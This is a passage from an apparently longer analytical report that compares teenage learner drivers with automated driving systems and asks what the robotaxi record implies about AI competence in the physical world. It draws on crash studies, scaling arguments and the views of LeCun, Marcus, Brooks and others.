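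Simulated road users can behave unrealistically. Copies of one policy may be too cooperative, while vehicles trained to cause crashes may attack in ways that people almost never would. A planner that practises mainly against such attackers could become too cautious and brake for harmless traffic. Seyam and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the attacks to about 14% of the training samples. Pedestrians are even harder to simulate. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow uses the same vehicle equations to move cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so its pedestrians presumably can't jump sideways or step back onto the kerb.

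### Checking a simulator against the road

Engineers can check the images by rebuilding a recorded drive in simulation, feeding the simulated sensor data to the driving software and seeing whether it plans the same path as it did from the real data. They can check the traffic by comparing how often simulated and real vehicles crash or nearly crash, as Chen and colleagues did with their power-law model. Track tests like those of Feng and colleagues use a real car's brakes and steering, but the other vehicles are still virtual.

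All of these checks work best for common events. Engineers have few or no recordings of the rarest events to compare with simulations, and a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic well may still simulate floods inaccurately. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a simulated accident rate is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate how real traffic behaves.

A developer could test its simulator more strictly by publishing a prediction before releasing new software. Suppose the simulator predicts that the cars will enter one in every 10,000 freeway closures, and the fleet then encounters 10,000 closures and enters 11. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the simulator must be missing something about real closures. Waymo normally tests its software in simulation before release, but its cars still entered closed lanes after the June update. A published prediction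 would have shown whether the simulated closures were too easy or the company knew that some failures would remain and judged the risk acceptable.

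## Human learner drivers compared with automated systems

Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, but a person can get a driving licence after a few hundred or a few thousand real ones. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the AI researcher Yann LeCun notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best automated systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and still drive less reliably. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he asked where his Level 5 (fully automated) car was and repeated the 20-hour figure.

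The claim that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours doesn't specify how well they drive afterward or how much they knew beforehand. Both matter because "learning to drive" can mean many different things. ALVINN, for example, learned to steer a van in under five minutes, but Pomerleau still had to abandon the system.

### What 20 hours of practice buys

The first few hours mostly teach control of the car. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) cites a study in which novices needed about six hours to steer, brake, turn and reverse reasonably well. Nobody knows how much practice it takes to judge other drivers' speed and intentions. The usual US recommendation is 50 hours of supervised practice, and the Australian state of Victoria requires 120, so 20 hours is on the low side.

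Some teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. The National Academies' *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (2025) analyses recordings from the cars of 82 learners in Virginia. The half who practised least averaged 17 hours, below the state's requirement of 45, and the other half averaged 52.7. The 17 hours included about two at night and two and a half on fast roads. About 86% of the trips followed familiar routes, and an adult was nearly always in the car.

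Practice on this scale includes few rare events. Twenty hours at 30 mph is 600 miles, and only about 6% of learners would encounter a situation that occurs once every 10,000 miles. If these drivers later cope with a flooded road or a police officer's hand signals, they probably didn't learn how during practice.

New drivers are far from safe. *Crash rates over time among younger and older drivers* (Simons-Morton, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) used cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars in six parts of the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had one crash per 12,000 miles, compared with one per 52,000 miles for drivers aged 35 to 55. These counts include light knocks that nobody would report to the police. In the researchers' statistical model, the teenagers' crash rate was four times as high as the older drivers' (confidence interval 2.3 to 7.0), although the teenagers had an average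 of 1.3 years of driving experience, including supervised practice.

A comparison within families gave almost the same ratio. Simons-Morton, Ouimet and colleagues (2011), in *Crash and risky driving involvement among novice adolescent drivers and their parents*, followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months. The teenagers had 279 crashes and near crashes and their parents had 34. Adjusted for how much each group drove, the teenagers' rate was 3.9 times their parents' rate.

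The adult in the passenger seat seems to account for much of a learner's good safety record. *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* describes a US National Institutes of Health study of 90 Virginia teenagers. While they had learner's permits, they had crashes and near misses at about the same rate as adults. In their first three months of driving alone, their rate was eight times as high as in the previous three months.

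The teenagers can't have lost their skill when they got their licences. Before then, their parents had presumably been warning them of hazards, choosing easier trips and discouraging risks. A good record under supervision is therefore weak evidence of skill, whether the driver is a learner or a Level 2 car.

Inexperience isn't the only cause of the increase. The teenagers accelerated, braked and turned harder by day and on dry roads than at night or on wet ones, which suggests that they took risks when they felt safe. More examples of good driving wouldn't necessarily stop them from taking those risks.

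### How quickly new drivers become safer

Studies disagree about how long the dangerous period lasts. The largest study below is the AAA Foundation's *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (2011), which covers 256,975 crashes in North Carolina. The New Jersey and California results come from the 2020 study's review of earlier work.

| Drivers | Measure | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
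| North Carolina, licensed at 16 or 17 | Crashes per licensed driver | Sharp fall, but slower for rear-end crashes |
| New Jersey, licensed at 17 to 20 | Crashes per licensed driver | Fall for about six months |
| California, licensed at 16 | Crashes per licensed driver | Significant fall only after 25 to 36 months |
| Virginia, 90 teenagers | Crashes and near misses | No fall in the first year |
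| Six US regions, aged 16 or 17 | Crashes per mile | No significant fall in 24 months |

Much of the disagreement may come from small samples. In the six-region study, the teenagers' crash rate was 29% lower in the second year than in the first, but the second year had only 25 crashes, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about half to a slight rise. The study also counted time from when each driver joined, so many participants may already have been past their steepest improvement. According to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, drivers learn fastest in their first 1,000 miles and six months of driving alone.

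The North Carolina study is better evidence of an early fall in crashes because it includes so many of them. It counts crashes per driver, not per mile, but if new drivers gradually drove more, their risk per mile fell even faster than their crashes per driver. Crashes that involved turning left, pulling out of a driveway or running off the road declined especially quickly. The researchers were surprised that teenagers were still learning such seemingly simple skills after a compulsory year of supervised driving.

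Some of new drivers' improvement may have little to do with skill. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) followed newly qualified drivers, who reported changes in their thrill-seeking and their feelings about being a driver, as well as in their skill.

It isn't clear how much extra supervised practice helps. In the Virginia data, learners who averaged 52.7 hours of practice went on to have fewer crashes and near crashes per hour than those who averaged 17. But the benefit appeared mainly among girls, and boys with more practice did worse in their first months of driving alone. Families chose how much to practise, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

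After twenty hours of practice, a teenager can drive acceptably with an adult beside them, but becoming as safe as a middle-aged driver takes much longer.

### What a 16-year-old already knows

LeCun counts 16,000 waking hours in the first four years of life. At about 14.5 waking hours a day, the next 12 years add about 64,000, for a total of about 80,000 by age 16. Twenty hours of driving practice is about one four-thousandth of that total.

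Much of this experience is useful on the road. In an outline for Meta AI, LeCun notes that babies learn that a hidden object still exists and, by about nine months, that unsupported things fall. He also gives the example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it can be slippery. Children also learn to read people. Before crossing a street, for example, they judge whether a driver has seen them. A child who spends half an hour a day in cars has been a passenger for about 2,900 hours by age 16, though without touching the controls and often without watching the road.

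A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much prior knowledge can speed up learning. They changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, monsters and other objects. Players of the normal version finished in under two minutes, while players of the altered version took more than 20, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Several of these changes had little effect on a reinforcement learning program, because it had no such knowledge to begin with. Learner drivers also benefit from prior knowledge, and they drive on roads that engineers designed for human eyes and habits.

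However, general experience can't replace practice behind the wheel. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people in Ohio, where only applicants under 18 must take driver training. Those aged 16 and 17 did better in the licensing examination than those aged 18 to 24. People who got their licences at 18 also crashed more than those who got theirs at 16, despite two more years of life experience. These groups may differ in income and in their reasons for waiting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

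### Does childhood explain the gap?

Sample efficiency is how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The LessWrong post argues that most of the apparent human advantage disappears in a fair comparison, because a teenager with 30 hours of practice has also had nearly two decades of what AI developers would call pretraining.

Patel disagrees in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, arguing that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. That would be 80 million to 800 million hours.

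Whether Patel's estimate is right depends on what counts as the car's data. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised software, which at 30 mph is some 330 million hours, or about 4,000 times a teenager's waking life. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles, at 20 mph, come to about 170 times. But engineers select only a small part of what the cars record for training. The largest published training sets are much closer to a teenager's waking life. EMMA was still improving at 203,000 hours, which is 2.5 times as long, and the Waymo study of scaling laws used 447,000, which is 5.6 times as long. Those are research models, so the estimate could still be right for the systems on the road, but Patel's essay doesn't give the figures behind it.

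Evolution also complicates the count. Patel argues that it can't have supplied a trained brain, because the genome is too small to hold the parameters. The genome's 3 billion base pairs carry at most about 750 megabytes, much less than the 16 gigabytes of memory in Tesla's current car computer. Evolution could still have provided something compact and valuable, such as curiosity or an efficient way of learning. Any inherited help must be general, because humans evolved before cars existed.

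Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes also doubt that the volume of sensory data explains human intelligence, since people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. The argument is good for intelligence in general but much weaker for driving, because learner drivers need to see.

The LessWrong post puts particular weight on size. A Tesla's computer has room for perhaps 32 billion parameters, while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and larger models generally need less data. Patel replies that this effect is limited. In a common formula for language models, the loss is

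L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large model removes the middle term. The last term can then grow to fill the space, so the same loss needs less data by a factor of

(1 + r)^(1/β),

where r is the middle term divided by the last one. With the constants from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of language models, r is 0.82 and β is 0.28 when a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data. The factor is then about 8.5, close to Patel's figure of ten.

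But a model that has to fit in a car may be far smaller than optimal. If r were 9, the factor would be about 3,700, enough to explain most of the gap that Patel describes. These constants come from text, so the numbers only illustrate how strongly the factor depends on r. Waymo's student models also weaken the argument that model size explains the gap, because they learn from models too large to fit in a car.

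Byrnes accepts that 30 hours of practice and a fleet's mileage are not comparable. In his reply to the post, he argues instead that no existing general learning program would become a human-level driver after 30 hours of driving practice, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he says, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

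The post's author partly agrees, accepting that some ideas about learning are still missing. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person. Even on this optimistic forecast, the program would need about two years of varied driving experience, far more than a teenager gets, and over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's car computer.

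The lack of any such car supports Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, because companies have little commercial reason to find out how cheaply they could build one. A company can't sell a driverless taxi that drives only as well as a teenager on their first day driving alone. It needs a much safer car, and it already has a fleet to collect more data. Byrnes's central claim still seems right, since nobody has shown a system that learns to drive from childhood-like experience and a few dozen hours of practice.

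### Hazards and unfamiliar situations

New drivers are poor at anticipating hazards. *HazAPP*, a trial plan for an app that helps parents teach this skill, cites research attributing more than 45% of novice crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard. Its examples of hazards are a child running into the street and an upcoming lane closure. Waymo's cars have repeatedly mishandled situations like the lane closure.

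Learner drivers and automated systems probably drive towards road closures for different reasons. A teenage learner most likely hasn't looked far enough ahead or is too busy controlling the car. Once they notice the cones, they understand that the road is closed. Software may detect every cone and still not treat the lane as closed.

Vision-language models should in principle bring some of the missing background knowledge. So far the results are mixed:

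- *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested such models on road scenes from Bangladesh and found that all of them were weak at anticipating hidden risks.
- *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose models can predict where people will look when they search a picture, even if the thing they are looking for isn't there. This could help a car to watch the places where hazards may appear, but the researchers have yet to test it on moving scenes.
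- *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) gave people and models the same basic questions about driving scenes. The best model answered 57% correctly, compared with 62.5% for people. But the best human score was 65% with animated images and 56% with a collage of stills, so the format mattered more than the difference between person and machine.

The table puts the main comparisons together.

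| | Teenager after 20 hours | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Driving data | About 600 miles | 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study |
| Other experience | About 80,000 waking hours | From none to a large part of the internet |
| Safety in ordinary traffic | Similar to adults when supervised, much worse alone | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers for Waymo, on mapped streets and with remote assistance |
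| Unfamiliar situations | Not measured | Some repeated failures, but no overall rate |

Waymo's cars therefore drive much more safely than the teenager in LeCun's example. Teenagers may still be better at generalizing, because many of their crashes happen during left turns and in queues of traffic, which are hardly novel situations. Crash rates don't measure this ability, and the best evidence that teenagers are better at it is a handful of stories such as Hogan's first traffic break, which concerned an adult. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that a 15-year-old knows much less than an AI model but knows it "much more deeply". This matches many people's impression, but it isn't a measurement.

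### An experiment with 20 hours of driving

Researchers could measure the gap between human learners and automated systems by giving a broadly pretrained model the same practice as a teenager. The model would first learn from general video, text and simulated physical tasks. Its data could include about 3,000 hours filmed from a passenger's seat, to match what a teenager has seen, but no recordings of anyone's steering or braking. It would then drive for 20 hours in a realistic simulator while an instructor corrected it, and a group of teenagers would do the same.

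The instructor matters because people learn from feedback on their own mistakes. Engineers could use DAgger to train the model on the instructor's corrections.

Both groups would then drive alone, first in ordinary traffic and then in scenes that neither had practised, such as a police traffic break or an officer who disappears behind a lorry. If the scenes were independent, about 200 unfamiliar ones per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%. Other copies of the model would get 200 or 2,000 hours of practice. If a copy needed 2,000 hours to match the teenagers, it would have needed 100 times as much practice as they did, and childhood experience of the kind the model had received could not explain that remaining gap. Training the same model from random parameters would show how much the pretraining had helped.

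Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia came nearest to testing how well a system can learn from so little driving. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), they trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings and tested them in places that the training data didn't cover. They also ran the models in a simulator and measured the average distance between failures. The smallest dataset is slightly shorter than LeCun's 20 hours, though the models went through it 20 times in training. About 92% of the driving was lane keeping, so 16 hours contain only about 50 minutes of turns and half an hour of lane changes. The models were simple image networks that learned by copying recorded paths, and they had no instructor and nothing like a teenager's knowledge of the world.

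EMMA's pretraining brings it closer to a human learner. The nuScenes dataset contains only 15 hours of driving, so Hwang and colleagues' comparison on it already tested broad pretraining with less than 20 hours of practice. Starting from Gemini helped, but an open-loop test can't show whether the model could have driven on its own.

Work on games suggests that the full experiment is worth trying. The LessWrong post describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned from 2,500 hours of Minecraft video. Given the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of those hours, it learned most of what a version given the actions for all 2,500 hours learned about the effects of actions. A teenager who has spent thousands of hours as a passenger and 20 hours at the wheel has a similar mix of experience. For the video part of the experiment, LeCun's lecture describes V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million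 hours of unlabelled video, about 12 times a 16-year-old's waking life. Researchers have adapted it to plan robot movements, but LeCun mentions no attempt in the lecture to teach it to drive.

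## What driving does and does not show about general physical competence

Some people take the long delay in automated driving as proof that current AI methods lack something essential for the physical world. Others see robotaxis as the first robots to succeed among the general public, and expect household and factory robots to follow. Both sides cite the same driving record, so they mostly disagree about what it implies.

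### Missing understanding

LeCun asks why AI can write code and win mathematics olympiads but can't clear a dinner table, which he says any ten-year-old can do at the first attempt. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) quotes him telling a summit in India, "We're missing something big." He wants a learned model that predicts the consequences of an action, so that a system can search for a plan before it moves. Unlike the generative world models in driving simulators, it would predict an abstract description of the outcome instead of every pixel.

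LeCun also argues that text alone can't teach this. By his count, a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes over 16,000 waking hours, through two million optic nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second. That is slightly more data than the text used to train a language model. But a shortage of visual data isn't what holds back automated driving, because at the same 2 megabytes a second, Waymo's 4,000 or so cars would record as much in four hours. LeCun's case therefore depends on how a system learns from such data, and slow progress in driving doesn't show that his method would do better. His company, AMI Labs, is developing that method, and his lecture describes robot experiments but no driving.

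The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the trouble is outliers, or cases far from the training examples. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he discusses a crash involving an overturned double trailer. According to Koopman, the system had not trained on pictures of such a thing and couldn't identify it. Marcus argues that a driver needs an abstract rule, such as not running into big things, and that neural networks are bad at acquiring such rules because they learn from similarity to examples. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

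Waymo's cars partly support Marcus's view that self-driving cars need rules. Lidar can detect a solid object even if the software can't identify it, and a separate layer checks every planned path against physical limits. But in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023), Marcus also called it insane to scale up robotaxis without a serious solution to edge cases. The Cruise accident followed within two months, while Waymo went on to build a good crash record without any general solution. His rule about avoiding big things also wouldn't keep a car out of an empty closed lane.

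Brooks (2026) complains instead that the companies delivered something other than what they promised. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the eighth annual review of his forecasts, he accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he did not expect before 2032, but he doesn't count it as driverless because people help the cars remotely.

Brooks also describes an encounter outside his house, on a steep street where two cars can rarely pass. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of his lorry, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked at the car until it stopped or backed up. He thinks any human driver would have realized that the lorry would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round. The Waymo finally turned round, and Brooks infers that a remote assistant had directed it.

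The story illustrates what the software can lack, because the car had to consider both an overhanging load and another driver's intentions. But it is one encounter, and Brooks is guessing about the remote assistant. Whether a car with remote help counts as driverless is mostly a matter of definition, and settling it wouldn't show how often the software fails.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks contrasts Waymo with his own company, Robust AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories without remote operators. Those robots also have human help, though, because anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it.

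### Moravec's paradox and the contrast with mathematics

LeCun's comparison is a form of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. LeCun's version is that things easy for humans are difficult for AI, and vice versa. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes the weaker claim that human difficulty is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. If Erdil is right, how easy people find clearing a table is weak evidence of when robots will manage it.

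The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the pattern and that it may result from which tasks researchers find interesting. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 400 tasks are divided evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers overlook 90 of the 100 tasks that are easy for both and 90 of the 100 that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 220 is −0.82.

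Narayanan adds that researchers used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Ordinary driving now seems to have followed the same course. Most adults find it easy, and it was hard to automate for decades, yet Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The paradox did not help predict when either advance would come.

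AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than in driving. LeCun's list of what AI can do includes winning olympiads and proving theorems, but in November 2026 Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on how they handle closed lanes.

This counts somewhat against Marcus's general claim about outliers, since olympiads set new problems every year, though a new problem may still resemble old ones. The contrast fits better with Narayanan's suggestion that AI improves quickly where it can make millions of attempts and get immediate, accurate feedback on each. Proof-checking software provides such feedback in mathematics. A driving simulator can do the same for collisions, but nothing can check as reliably whether a car has understood a police officer. If this explanation is right, the gap between mathematics and driving is due more to differences in feedback than to any special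 difficulty of the physical world.

Software falls in between. Tests can catch many errors before a program runs anywhere important, but they don't show whether it does what people wanted. Brooks recalls that ChatGPT once told him to use library functions that didn't exist, and that the linker, which joins the parts of a program, rejected them. He now credits specialized coding assistants with real progress, though in a narrow field.

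### From cars to other robots

The optimistic view is that driving needed scale and good engineering, and that other robots need the same. Waymo says that larger models let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters in a scene. It also says that a continuous cycle of finding failures, retraining and testing lets it work through rare situations systematically. Its British competitor Wayve calls its technology "embodied AI" and has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Tesla is developing humanoid robots alongside its cars, and Nvidia offers its Cosmos models for the physical world in general.

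Waymo doesn't claim that scale was enough. Its executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a physical machine has no refresh button. The company also considers it a "false summit" to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone, because some problems appear only once the car has sole responsibility. Wayve's London rides with Uber, launched in September (Wayve, 2026), are supervised, so they don't yet refute this argument. If Waymo is right, even going from supervised to driverless cars requires a lot of new work, and going from driving to kitchen tasks should require more.

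Cars also have an advantage in collecting data. A suitably equipped car records both the scene and the correct use of the controls whenever a person drives it, and the trip is useful apart from the data. A video of someone drying a glass doesn't record how hard they grip it. Brooks argues that current methods for training robots are designed to ignore forces and inertia, and so leave out much of what the robots need to learn.

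The most direct measurement of transfer comes from *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), which describes a vision-language model for both driving and robot tasks. Its developers trained versions on different mixtures of data:

- The version trained only on driving did well at driving but much worse on robot tasks.
- The version trained only on robot tasks did well at both.
- Mixing the two, with about the same amount of training, improved the results on robot tasks but slightly reduced those on driving.
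- Training in several stages gave the best overall result, with an average score of about 63% in each field.

Driving data helped with robot tasks, but only when mixed with other training data. The results also suggest that training on robot tasks prepares a model for driving better than the reverse. However, these benchmarks test skills such as identifying the useful part of an object or choosing the next step in a task, and don't require a robot to lift anything.

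Research on robot manipulation also suggests that broad training data helps. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that adding varied vision-language data and recordings from other types of robot substantially improved a robot model's performance on unseen tasks. This shows transfer from general knowledge and between robots, but not from cars. A similar experiment with driving recordings would test the optimists' claim much more directly.

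Even if the methods carry over, a robot that works in a laboratory needs much more work to become a product. Brooks considers it orders of magnitude harder to make something work at scale than to satisfy the first few dozen customers. The decade between Google's first successful 100-mile routes and Waymo's public driverless service supports his view.

### The cost of failure

A more charitable explanation for the delay is that people demand far more of cars than of other machines. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that drivers' illusion that they are all above average has slowed the adoption of automated cars. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, reports 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. An automated car would therefore need a very low rate of fatal mistakes just to match the average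 driver.

The table compares driving with two other tasks. The driving figures are based on crash data and assumed speeds of 30 mph for deaths and 20 mph for city injuries. The other two rows are guesses at what a customer might accept.

| Task | Acceptable failure rate | Hours of work per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, deaths | One per 84 million miles (US average) | 2.8 million |
| Driving, injury crashes | One per 265,000 miles (Waymo's human benchmark) | 13,000 |
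| Clearing the table, 15 minutes a day | One broken dish a month | 7.5 |
| Warehouse picking, 600 items an hour | One dropped item in 1,000 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, a car has to work 1,800 to 8,000 times as long without an injury crash as the other robots do without a breakage, a difference of three to four nines of reliability. Karpathy remembers Tesla gaining two or three nines in five years. At that rate, the difference would account for roughly five to ten years of delay. This is a substantial part of the history, though the estimate depends on guesses about dishes and on Karpathy's memory.

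Versatile robots have not appeared even where mistakes do little harm, which suggests that the safety requirement is not the main obstacle. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated a home robot that could get around a cluttered house and manage even a single step, and by summer he still knew of none. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but their task is narrow. Unequal investment may partly explain the absence of versatile robots, since Marcus estimates that over $100 billion has been spent on driverless cars.

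Some household tasks also require a high standard of safety. If a robot helps an elderly person out of the bath, dropping them once a month would be unacceptable. Brooks estimates that the danger from a walking robot rises roughly with the cube of its weight, so halving the weight would cut the danger to about an eighth. But the lighter robot would probably be too weak for the job.

An extreme standard also doesn't explain the failures that led to California's freeway ban. Nobody was hurt in them, and learner drivers are normally required to stay out of closed lanes.

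### Three controls and very little contact

Driving may be too unusual a task to support conclusions about robots in general. Brooks counts three controls in a car (steering, engine torque and braking) and around 80 joints in a humanoid robot. He asks how anyone can expect to control the robot if the car is too hard to make safe.

If each control or joint had only ten possible settings, the car would have 1,000 combinations and the robot 10⁸⁰. But in the cases described earlier, the cars mostly went where their software had decided to go, and the decisions were wrong. Brooks's comparison assumes instead that cars fail because their controls are hard to operate. A humanoid would have to make equally good decisions and also solve a problem of balance and movement that a car doesn't have, so the cars' bad decisions are little evidence of how hard that problem is.

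Brooks makes another, more useful distinction between "situated" machines, which respond directly to the world around them, and "embodied" machines, which have bodies whose actions immediately affect what they sense. He thinks many companies treat robots as if they were merely situated, like characters in a video game.

Good mechanical design can sometimes make this treatment reasonable. For example, a suction gripper bends to fit a package and holds it by force, so the software mainly has to choose where to place the gripper. Tyres, brakes and smooth roads arguably do something similar for a car. On a dry road, the software can choose a path and leave most of the physics to the machinery. Software controlling a hand that has to find a key in a pocket can't rely on the hardware in this way.

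Roads are also unusually predictable. They have standard signs, painted lanes and laws about where everyone should go. Homes lack these, and Brooks says the homes shown in demonstrations of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He points out that by age four, children can open doors with unfamiliar handles in a house they have never visited.

For these reasons, success at driving is weak evidence that a robot could learn to cook or nurse. Driving failures are also weak evidence for LeCun's claim about the physical world. Five of the six documented cases compared earlier involved human conventions: ramp closures, coned-off lanes, school buses, hand signals and a police traffic break. A driver could be an expert on how objects move and still not know why a police car was weaving across a freeway. Only the flooded road was mainly a matter of physics.

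The failures are still relevant to household robots. A robot that tidies a desk has to guess which papers someone wants to keep, and one that clears a table has to notice who is still eating. The driving record is therefore better evidence of how machines deal with people's intentions and customs than of how they would handle a slippery plate.

### General models in place of remote staff

Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of edge cases. If a general model that works with both images and text could answer the questions that cars now send to people, robotaxis might lose their most obvious dependence on human common sense.

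Several recent results support this hope. In the manipulation study, vision-language data helped robots with tasks they had not practised. Some driving models also explained rare scenes better in writing than they planned paths through them. Developers also use such models outside the vehicle. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use semantic reasoning and generative AI to find rare failures and produce training data for them.

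Vision-language models are slow, but this matters less if they replace remote staff than if they control a car in real time. Even at SteerVLA's 2.5 seconds per decision, a model could answer a question about a lane closure faster than a person could. If the mobile network still worked, a model could also handle a power cut more easily, because a company can add computers faster than trained staff.

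Reliability is the bigger problem. In its August 2026 post, Waymo called vision-language models crucial in situations such as a police officer using hand signals at a collision. By November the company was recalling its cars because they might not stay stopped for a person directing traffic. The model may not have been at fault, because the officer in the reported case was briefly hidden and another part of the software may have dropped the instruction. Still, a model that can interpret a gesture evidently doesn't guarantee that the car will keep obeying it.

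The manipulation study found that general knowledge helped, but it also found a related difficulty in connecting that knowledge to action. One method it tested converted robot movements into short codes that a model could learn to predict like words. Adding these codes to the vision-language training did not improve overall performance and made the robot worse at unseen tasks.

People make mistakes too, as the Michigan agent did about the school bus. But a person probably makes different mistakes from the car's software, so a person is useful as a second opinion. A general model that learned from images similar to the software's might misread the same scenes, and every car that consulted it could get the same wrong answer.

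Companies could test a model as a replacement for their agents by giving it 10,000 logged requests, along with the video each agent saw. Experts would judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. Only serious errors would matter much, so the experts should record what each wrong answer would have made the car do. A good result would show that the model can answer the car's requests, but the model wouldn't help in scenes where the car doesn't send one.

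### Observations that would separate the views

The five views are partly compatible. For instance, driving could have needed both better methods and an unusually high standard of safety. But the views conflict on several points that researchers could check.

| View | Point of disagreement | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods lack understanding | Whether more data and larger models improve the response to new kinds of situation | First encounters go wrong as often as before, despite much larger models and fleets |
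| Scale and engineering carry over | Whether experience of driving helps a robot act | Driving data reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs for real household tasks |
| The safety standard caused the delay | Whether versatile robots succeed where mistakes are cheap | Robots spread to varied, low-risk jobs while still failing once in a hundred attempts |
| Driving is too narrow | Whether skill at driving and skill with objects go together | Models that do best in rare driving scenes do no better than others at handling objects |
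| General models can supply common sense | Whether their knowledge reliably affects what the car does | Human help per mile falls sharply, with no increase in mistakes for which the car requested no help |

Brooks also considers the rate of human intervention the key metric for robotaxis, because he thinks it will determine whether they make money. The companies have this figure but won't publish it.

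Researchers wouldn't need any company's secrets to test whether training on driving helps a model control robots. They could take one general model and train three versions of it further, one on driving recordings, one on ordinary video and one on recordings of other robots, using the same amount of data for each. Each version would then learn the same household tasks on a real robot from the same few demonstrations. If the version trained on driving did no better than the one trained on ordinary video, the driving recordings would have taught the robot nothing that ordinary video couldn't.
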